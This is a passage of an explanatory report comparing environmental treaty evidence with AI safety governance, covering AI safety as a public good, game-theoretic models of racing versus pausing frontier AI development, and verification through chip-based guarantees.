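A finding of "no measurable effect" also leaves open the possibility that environmental treaties have some effect. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and sulphur emissions, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A 20 per cent cut with a standard error of 15 points gives 1.3, while a 1 per cent cut with a standard error of 0.3 points gives 3.3. The combined figure therefore shows how clearly the studies detected effects,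 but is a poor guide to how large those effects were. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show whether they work. Their advice that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort is stronger than this evidence supports.

Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal behaviour. The dispute over the Helsinki Protocol suggests that governments may instead sign when they have already begun to change.

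Böhmelt (2026), in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, studied whether six organizations that carry out environmental agreements made a difference between 2008 and 2018. When the organizations active in a country performed better, fine-particle pollution there fell slightly. Predicted pollution was about 26.3 units at the worst performance score and 25.5 at the best, a difference of 3 per cent. Organizations with more money and more independence from governments did better. Böhmelt compared the same countries over time, which removes fixed differences between them, but a government that becomes more competent could improve both the organizations' work and the air.

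### Effects that these comparisons miss

All three methods compare members with outsiders, so they cannot detect effects that a treaty has on both groups. Almer and Winkler note that measuring Kyoto's total effect would require a twin Earth without the protocol. The direction of the error depends on how the treaty affects outsiders.

| What outsiders do because of the treaty | Total cut | Effect that the comparison shows |
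|---|---|---|
| Cut 4 units by copying members' technology | 14 | 6 |
| Emit 4 more units because industry moves there | 6 | 14 |

Critics of the pessimistic findings usually raise the problem in the first row. Isaksen warns that countries near a treaty's members may adopt the members' policies and technology, which makes the treaty look weaker than it is. Aichele and Felbermayr's results for Kyoto suggest the problem in the second row.

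Early treaties can also prepare the way for later ones. The 1979 convention required no specific cuts, but it created the forum in which governments negotiated the protocols. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* models how one country's ratification can raise or lower the chance that others join related treaties. In the model, American ratification of the 1992 climate convention affected whether Mexico and Russia joined the convention on desertification. AirClim, an environmental group, points out that Kyoto's Adaptation Fund still operates although the protocol has no targets after 2020.

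These effects are plausible, but defenders of almost any treaty can claim them. A claim about technology should come with evidence that costs fell or outsiders adopted it faster after the treaty than before. If a treaty is credited with leading to a better one, the later treaty must also have changed behaviour. Kyoto's contribution to the Paris Agreement is hard to count as a large benefit if Paris mostly records what governments already intended to do.

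### Reading a claim that a treaty worked

1. What did the treaty require beyond existing plans? Forecasts and national laws from before the negotiations are better evidence of those plans than a government's later statements.
2. Who is missing from the record? Countries that refused to join or withdrew should count when judging the treaty, even though they don't count towards compliance.
3. Were members and outsiders on similar paths before the treaty? A graph of at least ten earlier years will often show whether the comparison is fair.
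4. When does the comparison start? If the effect appears only with one starting date, the reader needs a good reason for that date. Cuts made before governments began to negotiate are not the treaty's work.
5. Which places make up the comparison? For a synthetic control, the weights should be public and make sense. For an instrument, the reader should try to think of another way it could affect the outcome.
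6. Could the study have detected a realistic effect? A null result means little if the margin of error is wider than the cut the treaty was supposed to produce.
7. What happened outside the treaty? The answer should cover emissions that moved abroad as well as technology and policies that spread.
8. Do other methods give a similar answer? If they don't, a range is more honest than the most favourable estimate.

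## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Researchers can judge a climate treaty by tonnes of emissions, but AI safety has no comparable unit. It includes everything that prevents accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, from publishing research to guarding a model against theft. These tasks depend on different contributors and give them different incentives, so an agreement that works for one task may fail for another.

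### The case for the public good frame

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), a group of sixteen researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and other institutions, set out the case for the idea and its limits in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argued that a safety method protects people far beyond the company or country that paid for it, while its developer captures only part of the benefit. Markets therefore provide too little safety, which gives governments a reason to fund it together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

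Blomquist and colleagues distinguished the public good from the means of producing it. Every country benefits if the risk of an AI catastrophe is low. But the experts, computing power and tests that keep the risk low are often scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them.

They identified three difficulties with the frame:

- **Responsibility:** treating safety as everyone's task can weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the risk.
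- **Capabilities:** some safety work also makes AI systems more powerful, so sharing it may strengthen a rival.
- **Development:** safety rules may slow poorer countries' access to AI, much as those countries feared that emission limits would hold back their industries.

### Four goods under one name

Blomquist and colleagues sorted safety work into sum, weakest-link and best-shot public goods. Their scheme has no category for restraint, but the table below includes one.

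| Part of AI safety | Who benefits | Can anyone exclude others? | How contributions combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | All developers and the people their systems affect | Not after publication | Close to best shot |
| Secure handling of dangerous models | Everyone whom a stolen model could harm | No | Close to weakest link |
| Shared testing and incident reporting | Developers, regulators and users | Yes, by restricting access to the results | Mostly a sum, with a need for common standards |
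| Restraint in building frontier systems | Everyone exposed to the risk | No | Mutual restraint among a few |

**Published safety research** is close to a best-shot good because all laboratories can use a method that one of them discovers. Adoption is a separate problem because if five developers could each cause a disaster and four adopt the method, the fifth is as dangerous as before.

Publication also needs its own incentive. Suppose a developer can spend 20 to develop a method that adds 30 to the value of its products. It will do the research without a subsidy. But if publishing the method would cost it 15 in sales lost to competitors, it will keep the method secret, and a rule that forced it to publish would stop the research. A government would do better to pay for publication. For some methods, even that payment is unnecessary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research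 Priorities* (2025) notes that certain safety advances offer little competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

**Secure handling** mainly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of success against each of four and a 10 per cent chance against the fifth. A thief who picks the easiest target succeeds 10 per cent of the time, however much the other four improve their security.

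If thieves try all five, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 13.5 per cent. Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers that chance to 11.8 per cent, while halving the risk at just the careless one lowers it to 8.7 per cent. The careful developers may therefore gain by helping the careless one, as rich countries gained by paying for smallpox eradication elsewhere. But companies and governments may not want to help their rivals. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it also becomes pointless to guard equivalent models elsewhere.

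**Shared testing and incident reporting** is the easiest of the four to turn into a club. Suppose ten developers each have an incident to report. A developer that reports loses 4 through embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other nine gains 1 from reading the report. If all reports are public, every developer prefers to read the others' and keep its own secret. If only those who report can read the reports, a developer gains by joining once at least five others have joined. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) observes that private and group interests are easier to align when a good is excludable and nonrival. However, regulators and the public learn less if the club is closed. A law could instead require all ten to report publicly. Each would then lose 4 and gain 9 from the others' reports.

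Safety tests are useful to outsiders only if outsiders can trust the results. Developers largely control access to their models, though national institutes also test them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks all frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. It calls for several evaluating organizations at each company, with control over what they publish and no payment that depends on their findings.

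**Restraint** means that a developer delays or gives up systems it could build. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts. Restraint would lower the risk for every country, but only developers near the frontier can exercise it.

How developers' choices combine depends on the danger. If a single very capable system could cause a catastrophe, the most advanced developer sets the level of risk. Suppose developer A has reached a capability of 100 and developer B has reached 80. A can keep the highest capability at 100 by stopping, but only until B has gained another 20 units, and B can't lower it by stopping. If the danger comes from many systems in use at once, the problem is more like cutting emissions, because each developer's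 restraint reduces the total risk.

### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Blomquist and colleagues call the link between safety and capabilities the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can help people supervise a system and also build a more powerful one.

| Easier to separate from capabilities | Closely tied to capabilities |
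|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Research on alignment, which aims to make systems act as people intend |
| Testing protocols | Evaluations that themselves require advanced AI |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Improvements in reliability |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for supervising systems as they grow more capable |

The overlap can discourage a country from sharing safety work. Suppose a country gains 5 when a rival adopts a safety method, because an accident becomes less likely, but loses 7 because the rival's systems improve. It will therefore keep the method secret. If it can share a version that improves the rival's systems less, so that it still gains 5 but loses only 1, it has a net gain of 4 and a reason to share, so negotiators should begin with work from the left-hand column. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical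 Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds two other risks to check: revealing sensitive information and giving a rival an opportunity to do harm.

The overlap also lets companies describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, so a funder who wants to add to what the market provides can't rely on that label. Because alignment also has commercial value, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, advised governments to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

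### What has changed since 2016

The research group AI Impacts (2016) made an early attempt at this kind of classification, applying Barrett's categories to superintelligence (AI that vastly surpasses human abilities). It treated the technical problem of controlling such a system as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, and said that preventing one country from capturing all the benefits required mutual restraint. It expected governments to make a serious attempt at the technical problem unless they were racing one another, and suggested that a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons might support restraint.

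The AI Impacts analysis assumed that governments would lead development, although it acknowledged that companies led it at the time, as they still do. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly and with what safeguards to build them, and when to release them. But governments control important inputs, as the United States has shown by restricting exports of advanced chips. A treaty would therefore also depend on each government's ability to control its own companies.

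AI Impacts also thought that India, Brazil and Russia might rival the United States by the time superintelligence was within reach. So far, frontier development has stayed more concentrated than that. The 2016 classification also did not cover model security or incident reporting, which became urgent as systems grew more dangerous. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germans debated in 2026 whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against their country's financial system.

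### How the facts compare with climate change

| | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 states, and billions of people who burn fuel | A few companies in a few countries |
| Concentration | About twenty large emitters matter most, but no country produces the majority | Very high, with the United States far ahead in investment |
| Private gain from unsafe action | Cheaper energy and protection for existing industries | Earlier sales, a larger market share and possibly a military advantage |
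| Reversibility | Countries can cut emissions later, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | A developer can pause training or switch off a model it hosts, but can't recall stolen or published weights |
| Visibility of a breach | Fuel statistics and atmospheric measurements reveal large ones | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany together. The United States accounts for 84 per cent of the combined amount. These figures are from early 2025 and cover all AI, so they are only a rough guide to who can build frontier systems today. In October 2026, Chesterman still described computing power, cloud services and model development as concentrated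 in a few firms and jurisdictions.

The small number of actors makes an agreement easier. In the running example, a stable treaty has at most three members however many countries there are. A treaty that small achieves little when there are 200 contributors, but it allows full cooperation when there are only two or three. Each actor also matters more. The rise in American emissions in 2025 was only about 0.2 per cent of the world total, whereas a single company that loses control of a dangerous model could do much of the possible damage alone.

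The gain from unsafe action is harder to compare with the gain from polluting. A country that burns more coal saves money whether or not others do the same. An AI developer that skips a month of testing gains mainly by getting ahead of competitors that don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can lose market share if they delay. If all developers waited a month, each would lose much less. Companies could therefore lose little under a common rule, as long as it covers all close competitors.

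An AI safety agreement is harder to sustain because violations are hard to see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign one and continue development through classified programmes or private companies. Harstad's argument that compliance can be harder than participation is therefore stronger for AI than for climate change. Late detection is also worse for AI, because a country that emits too much for a year can make larger cuts afterwards, but more care with the next model cannot make up for the release of a dangerous one.

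Governments also disagree more about the problem of AI safety than about climate change. Chesterman contrasts the fairly clear scientific consensus on climate change with the lack of one on AI. Without a consensus, it is harder for governments to agree on the payoffs, let alone on a treaty.

### The present patchwork

AI governance already has many centres. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred institutions, which found that they were concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and little division of labour among them. Chesterman reports a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

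| Layer | Recent examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National institutes | Ten members of a testing network, and a new institute planned in Germany | Their powers vary, and China is not in the network |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary rules about when to add safeguards | Little evidence that they work over the long term |
| Laws | The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 | They differ between countries |
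| UN bodies | A scientific panel that first met in July 2026 | They have little power over companies |

The testing network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Wählisch notes that Germany had not yet decided what its institute should do when its researchers find a serious risk.

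The United States relies largely on voluntary scrutiny of frontier models before release, and Chesterman notes that the government keeps its tests classified. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June 2026 that brought an executive order on AI, a bipartisan draft federal bill and a proposal from OpenAI for a federal framework.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies invest too little in preparing a joint response to an emergency, because each pays for its own preparation while the benefits spread to all. Its proposed remedy includes shared protocols, a permanent forum and an exchange of plans for what each company would do if a given danger appeared.

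Several researchers see advantages in having many institutions govern AI. Kerry and colleagues call a single global body premature, because separate institutions can try different approaches and the others can continue if one fails. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a similar argument, drawing on Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's eight design principles to shared data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. Copying a set of safety tests costs almost nothing, but people still have to maintain the tests, so a shared collection needs rules about who does that. Garrido-Merchán also recognizes that free-riding and scarce computing power limit what communities sharing these resources can do.

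The patchwork suits some parts of AI safety better than others. Research benefits from several independent attempts, and national institutes can compare their tests. Security suffers if a developer can move to the country with the weakest rules. Restraint requires every frontier developer to take part, though it doesn't require a hundred institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly distinguishes preventing catastrophic concentrations of power, which requires coordination, from policies that societies can usefully experiment with.

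Ostrom's conditions are also only partly met. Companies often choose who monitors them, and voluntary frameworks have no graduated penalties. National governments could establish independent monitoring and graduated penalties by law. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI but not strategic rivalry over the most advanced systems, where governments pursue incompatible goals.

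Others want stronger central institutions. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. Chesterman doubts that governments will build anything so ambitious without a crisis, and notes that they showed little enthusiasm and offered very little money when they discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024.

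### The case against the public good frame

Companies already have private reasons to make AI safe. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a company that sells access to its AI gains from investing in safety even if accidents do not damage its reputation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that concerns about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to AI adoption, so safer products should sell better.

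This objection holds for only part of the problem. Suppose a developer can spend 10 on reliability and earn 12 more from customers. It doesn't need a treaty to do that. But if spending another 10 would earn it only 2 more, it won't spend the money, even if doing so would prevent harm worth 50 to people who aren't its customers. Public money and regulation should concentrate on the second kind of spending.

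An industry's reputation can be a public good for its members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI disaster comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island could turn the public against every developer. All firms would benefit from preventing it, but each could leave the expense to the others. The nuclear industry created a body in which operators check one another's safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was still far from playing that role in 2025.

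Another objection is that calling safety a public good can make it sound like a service that developers provide to the world, when it may be a duty not to endanger others. The incentives are the same under either description, but the descriptions differ on who should pay. If a factory poisons a river, most people would expect the factory to stop or to pay for the damage, rather than ask everyone downstream to contribute to clean water. Similarly, liability and regulation suit accidents and theft at identifiable companies better than voluntary contributions do. The public good frame remains useful for research and shared tests, which no single company has a duty to provide.

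Rivalry is a deeper problem for joint restraint. A government that wants AI mainly to gain an advantage over its rivals may not see restraint as a benefit unless it also fears that the race will end in a disaster it cannot escape.

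## Whether restraint in frontier AI is like cutting emissions or like an arms race

A country that free-rides on a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting emissions, but it gains no power over the other countries, which can carry on without it. A developer or government that breaks an agreement to slow AI development might gain far more, because a powerful enough system could let it dominate everyone who kept the agreement, as in an arms race. But if it loses control of the system, it suffers along with everyone else. Models of AI races differ mainly in how much weight they give to the prospect of dominance relative to the danger of losing control.

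### An early model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its own *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

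Suppose there are two teams and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. To remove that temptation, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.3/*e*.

| Hostility, *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

A narrow lead and hostile teams therefore make disaster more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams in the 2016 model also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. It also points out that the model is limited because disaster can never be worse than a hostile rival's victory, since both are worth 0 when *e* is 1. A government that fears extinction more than defeat would behave differently from the teams in the model.

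### When a joint pause can hold

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* drops this restriction. Two equally matched sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its system, *W* the value of winning, and *D* the harm to each side from a disaster. The essay assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good.

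- If both pause, each gets 0.
- If one builds alone, it gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and the other gets −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.
- If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel out and each gets −*qD*.

A side whose rival pauses has no reason to build if (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* is 0 or less, which means that

*q* ≥ *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is an equilibrium once the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough. The table uses *W* = 10 and *D* = 90.

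| What the two sides do | Payoff if *q* is 5% | Payoff if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| This side pauses, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 20 per cent, where joint restraint becomes an equilibrium but a joint race remains one.

Under the same payoffs, a side should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival also pauses is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*).

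| Chance of disaster, *q* | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

At the 10 per cent threshold, a government would have to be certain that its rival would show restraint. The essay correctly notes that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the trust required does. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the figure of 44 per cent for required trust would rise to 62.

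### Objections to the two-player model

The threshold depends on what each side believes. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The second expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds whatever the first does. The first expects this and builds as well, because it would get −18 by building and −26 by holding back. One government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race that would leave both worse off.

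The essay argues that company leaders already take the danger seriously enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. Altman's and Hassabis's descriptions would fit an estimate of 1 per cent. At that estimate, a pause is justified only if disaster is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. Governments may also disagree with the companies about the danger. *Why AGI is not like climate change* treats beliefs as the decisive variable, because the race stays a prisoner's dilemma only as long as both players think they can race and still control what they build.

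The value of winning is also disputed. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might give ageing leaders a chance to live far longer, which would make winning worth much more to them. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

A pause also delays new medicines and economic growth. If waiting lowered each side's payoff by 5 in the example, the threshold would rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

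The essay's model is too pessimistic about cooperation because it assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a side that joins a race adds no danger. Suppose instead that each side's system fails independently and that any failure is disastrous. If each system has a 20 per cent risk of failure, a second builder raises the total risk to 36 per cent. With *D* nine times *W*, pausing is then the best choice whatever the rival does once the risk for each system exceeds about 11 per cent. But if both sides use similar methods, their systems may be safe or unsafe together, in which case the second builder adds less danger.

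### Four outcomes between two states

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead of the other, and each either races or pauses. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and disaster lowers both states' payoffs by *C*. In the harshest version, the loser gets 0.

In the main example, a state that races against an equal rival that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 if it also pauses. Pausing is therefore the better reply to a pausing rival once *C* reaches about 1.6. By a similar calculation, pausing is the better reply to a racing rival only when *C* exceeds about 8.9.

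| Outcome | What the states do | *C* if the rivals are equal | *C* if the leader would win 88% of equal contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | – | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The last column follows from their formulas. A large lead removes the need for trust, because the leader can pause without much fear of defeat. But when disaster would be only moderately harmful, a large lead also pushes the laggard to take the risk that the leader has given up, because the laggard has little chance of winning a careful contest.

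If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the first cutoff for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also favours restraint, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

"Pausing" is a misleading name for the cautious choice in this model, because a state that pauses can still win, and without any risk. The choice is more like slow, careful development than a halt. The surveys behind the 15 per cent figure covered the dangers of advanced AI in general, so they don't show that careful development would remove the danger.

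Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move the world towards the outcomes with a pause. They point to open letters, opinion polls and government measures between 2023 and 2025. These measures included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Concern about AI has grown, but a new government can quickly change how much weight a state gives it.

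### Racing and pacing over time

Real developers can keep adjusting their speed as they watch their rivals. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a constant danger of a disaster that would end their profits. Pausing doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

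A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and falls at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1, because its own progress adds 2 and its rival's subtracts 1. If both pace, each firm's growth rate falls by half, to 0.5, which is worthwhile if the disaster rate from racing is higher than 0.5. If a firm slows down alone, its growth rate falls by 1 instead of 0.5, because it loses half of what its own progress adds while its rival keeps advancing at full speed.

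| Disaster rate | General condition | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

If time is measured in years, a rate of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year. The cutoffs are this high because the example assumes extremely fast profit growth. If profits responded a tenth as strongly, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.1, or about 5 and 10 per cent a year. Faster safety research lowers them too, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. With *g* = 0.9, they fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

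In the middle row, firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead earns 0.340 for each unit of initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.345 if it races at once. Slowing down alone therefore leaves it slightly worse off.

Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built. Suppose a rival learns of a system only when the developer deploys it, some time after building it. A firm that cheats can race during this delay and keep the lead it gains, even if the rival starts racing once it finds out. Below the lower cutoff, no agreement to pace can last, and above the upper one, pacing can survive any delay. Between them, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Their formula gives the following limits for the example, with time in years.

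| Disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |

Pacing in this model depends on each firm's threat to race forever if it discovers a violation. The threat is weak because both firms might prefer to start pacing again, and the grim strategy for climate treaties has the same problem. The model also has only two firms, and both know exactly how far safety research has progressed.

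Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, while Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous. Both results can be right. In the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, so it uses what it learns to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other, information also lets them detect cheating early. Publishing progress is therefore safest when developers have already agreed how to respond.

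### The case that racing is unavoidable

The strongest argument for racing accepts that a disaster is possible. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that governments will take the danger seriously only once they also see the military stakes. A country that is months behind might then be behind forever. Any agreement would be unstable, because a country could break it and win before the others reacted. Aschenbrenner added that climate treaties have gone badly although they deal with a much easier problem.

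Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, explained why nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison. A country can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused, and strike back if attacked. But building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act, in which case a country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with.

The danger of disaster does not necessarily stop a race either. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes an example, a 2025 model by Tan. Suppose a project has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and is worth 40 if it is. The leader gets four fifths of that value and pays 12 to build the system, and the follower gets one fifth. Each loses 100 in a disaster. The leader's expected payoff is −6.4 and the follower's is −13.6. Both would prefer that nobody built the system, but each would rather lead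 than follow. The expected loss from disaster is 20 in either position, so it does not affect which one they prefer.

Others emphasize who would win an AI race. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warned that if the United States did not tighten its controls on computing power, Chinese companies could overtake it and authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI. On this view, pausing while rivals continue increases the danger.

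These are good arguments against pausing alone and against trusting a promise that nobody can check, but they are weaker against a joint pause with reliable monitoring. Tan's result depends on the assumption that someone will build, which is what an agreement would be meant to change. The breakout argument depends on whether the others can notice cheating before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. If they need three months to notice, they can still respond to a cheat who needs a year, but not to one who needs a month.

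Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the reason for racing also makes a race dangerous. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. They argue that a race would also make loss of control more likely and threaten liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, as in a stag hunt, and would be better off cooperating. In some of the proposals that Fudenberg and Koh cite, the United States and China deter each other from racing by being ready to sabotage data centres. This threat could replace the missing retaliation, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

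### Concessions to the leader

An agreement to pace AI development requires the most from whoever is ahead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader slows down while the follower catches up. The leader might want something in return, but a payment can keep both sides in the agreement only if their total gain from a joint pause is at least the sum of what each would gain by building while the other paused. In the two-player example, if both sides put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, each would gain 5 by building while the other paused, which adds up to 10. A joint pause gives them 0 in total, so no payment between them can keep both in.

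Payments can help when the two sides disagree about the risk. Suppose the leader puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the follower puts it at 20 per cent. Breaking the agreement is worth 5 to the leader and −10 to the follower. If the follower offers concessions worth 6 for as long as the leader pauses, both prefer to comply. This has the same weakness as climate transfers, because a government that is paid for its scepticism has a reason to exaggerate it.

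Promises to share the benefits of AI are another kind of concession, since they make losing less frightening. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an unusual commitment from OpenAI's charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so rivals can hardly rely on the promise.

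In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants coordinated pacing that lets the United States keep its entire lead. That would make an agreement easier for the United States to accept and harder for China, which would have to stay behind.

### Linking an agreement to chips

Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a safer world, but a government can refuse to sell it advanced chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the chip is used, or block uses that break the rules. An international body would oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres.

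One proposal is to test about one finished device in a thousand. If someone secretly altered 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, rising to over 99 per cent for 5,000. Sampling is therefore good at exposing the large number of altered chips needed to train a forbidden model, but poor at catching a thief, who might need only one altered device to copy an existing model.

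Chips can reward cooperation only if access to them depends on cooperating. In June 2026 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that shares its supply chains and denies them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If China can't buy the chips whatever it does, the coalition can't threaten to withhold them if China refuses to slow down. Export controls may still widen the American lead, but that is a different goal from keeping countries in a treaty. The controls also become less effective as China learns to make better chips itself.

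Kapelko suggests a voluntary reward instead. A broker would help developers share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. The scheme would need no world government, but it would backfire if the research it paid for mainly made AI more capable.

### Requiring every leading developer to join

A minimum participation clause suits a stag hunt, because no developer has to slow down before the others are committed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that no AI company had paused, because none could be confident that the rest would follow. It quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause: several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop on the same terms, and each can verify that the others have stopped. The agreement must also set out what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

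Trust is harder to establish with more developers. If a pause needs a 44 per cent chance that all five rivals comply, and they decide independently, each must be about 85 per cent likely to comply. The clause should therefore name the developers that matter instead of requiring a number of signatures, because ten small companies can't make up for one missing leader. The list would need updating whenever a new company reached the frontier.

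### A danger threshold that nobody knows

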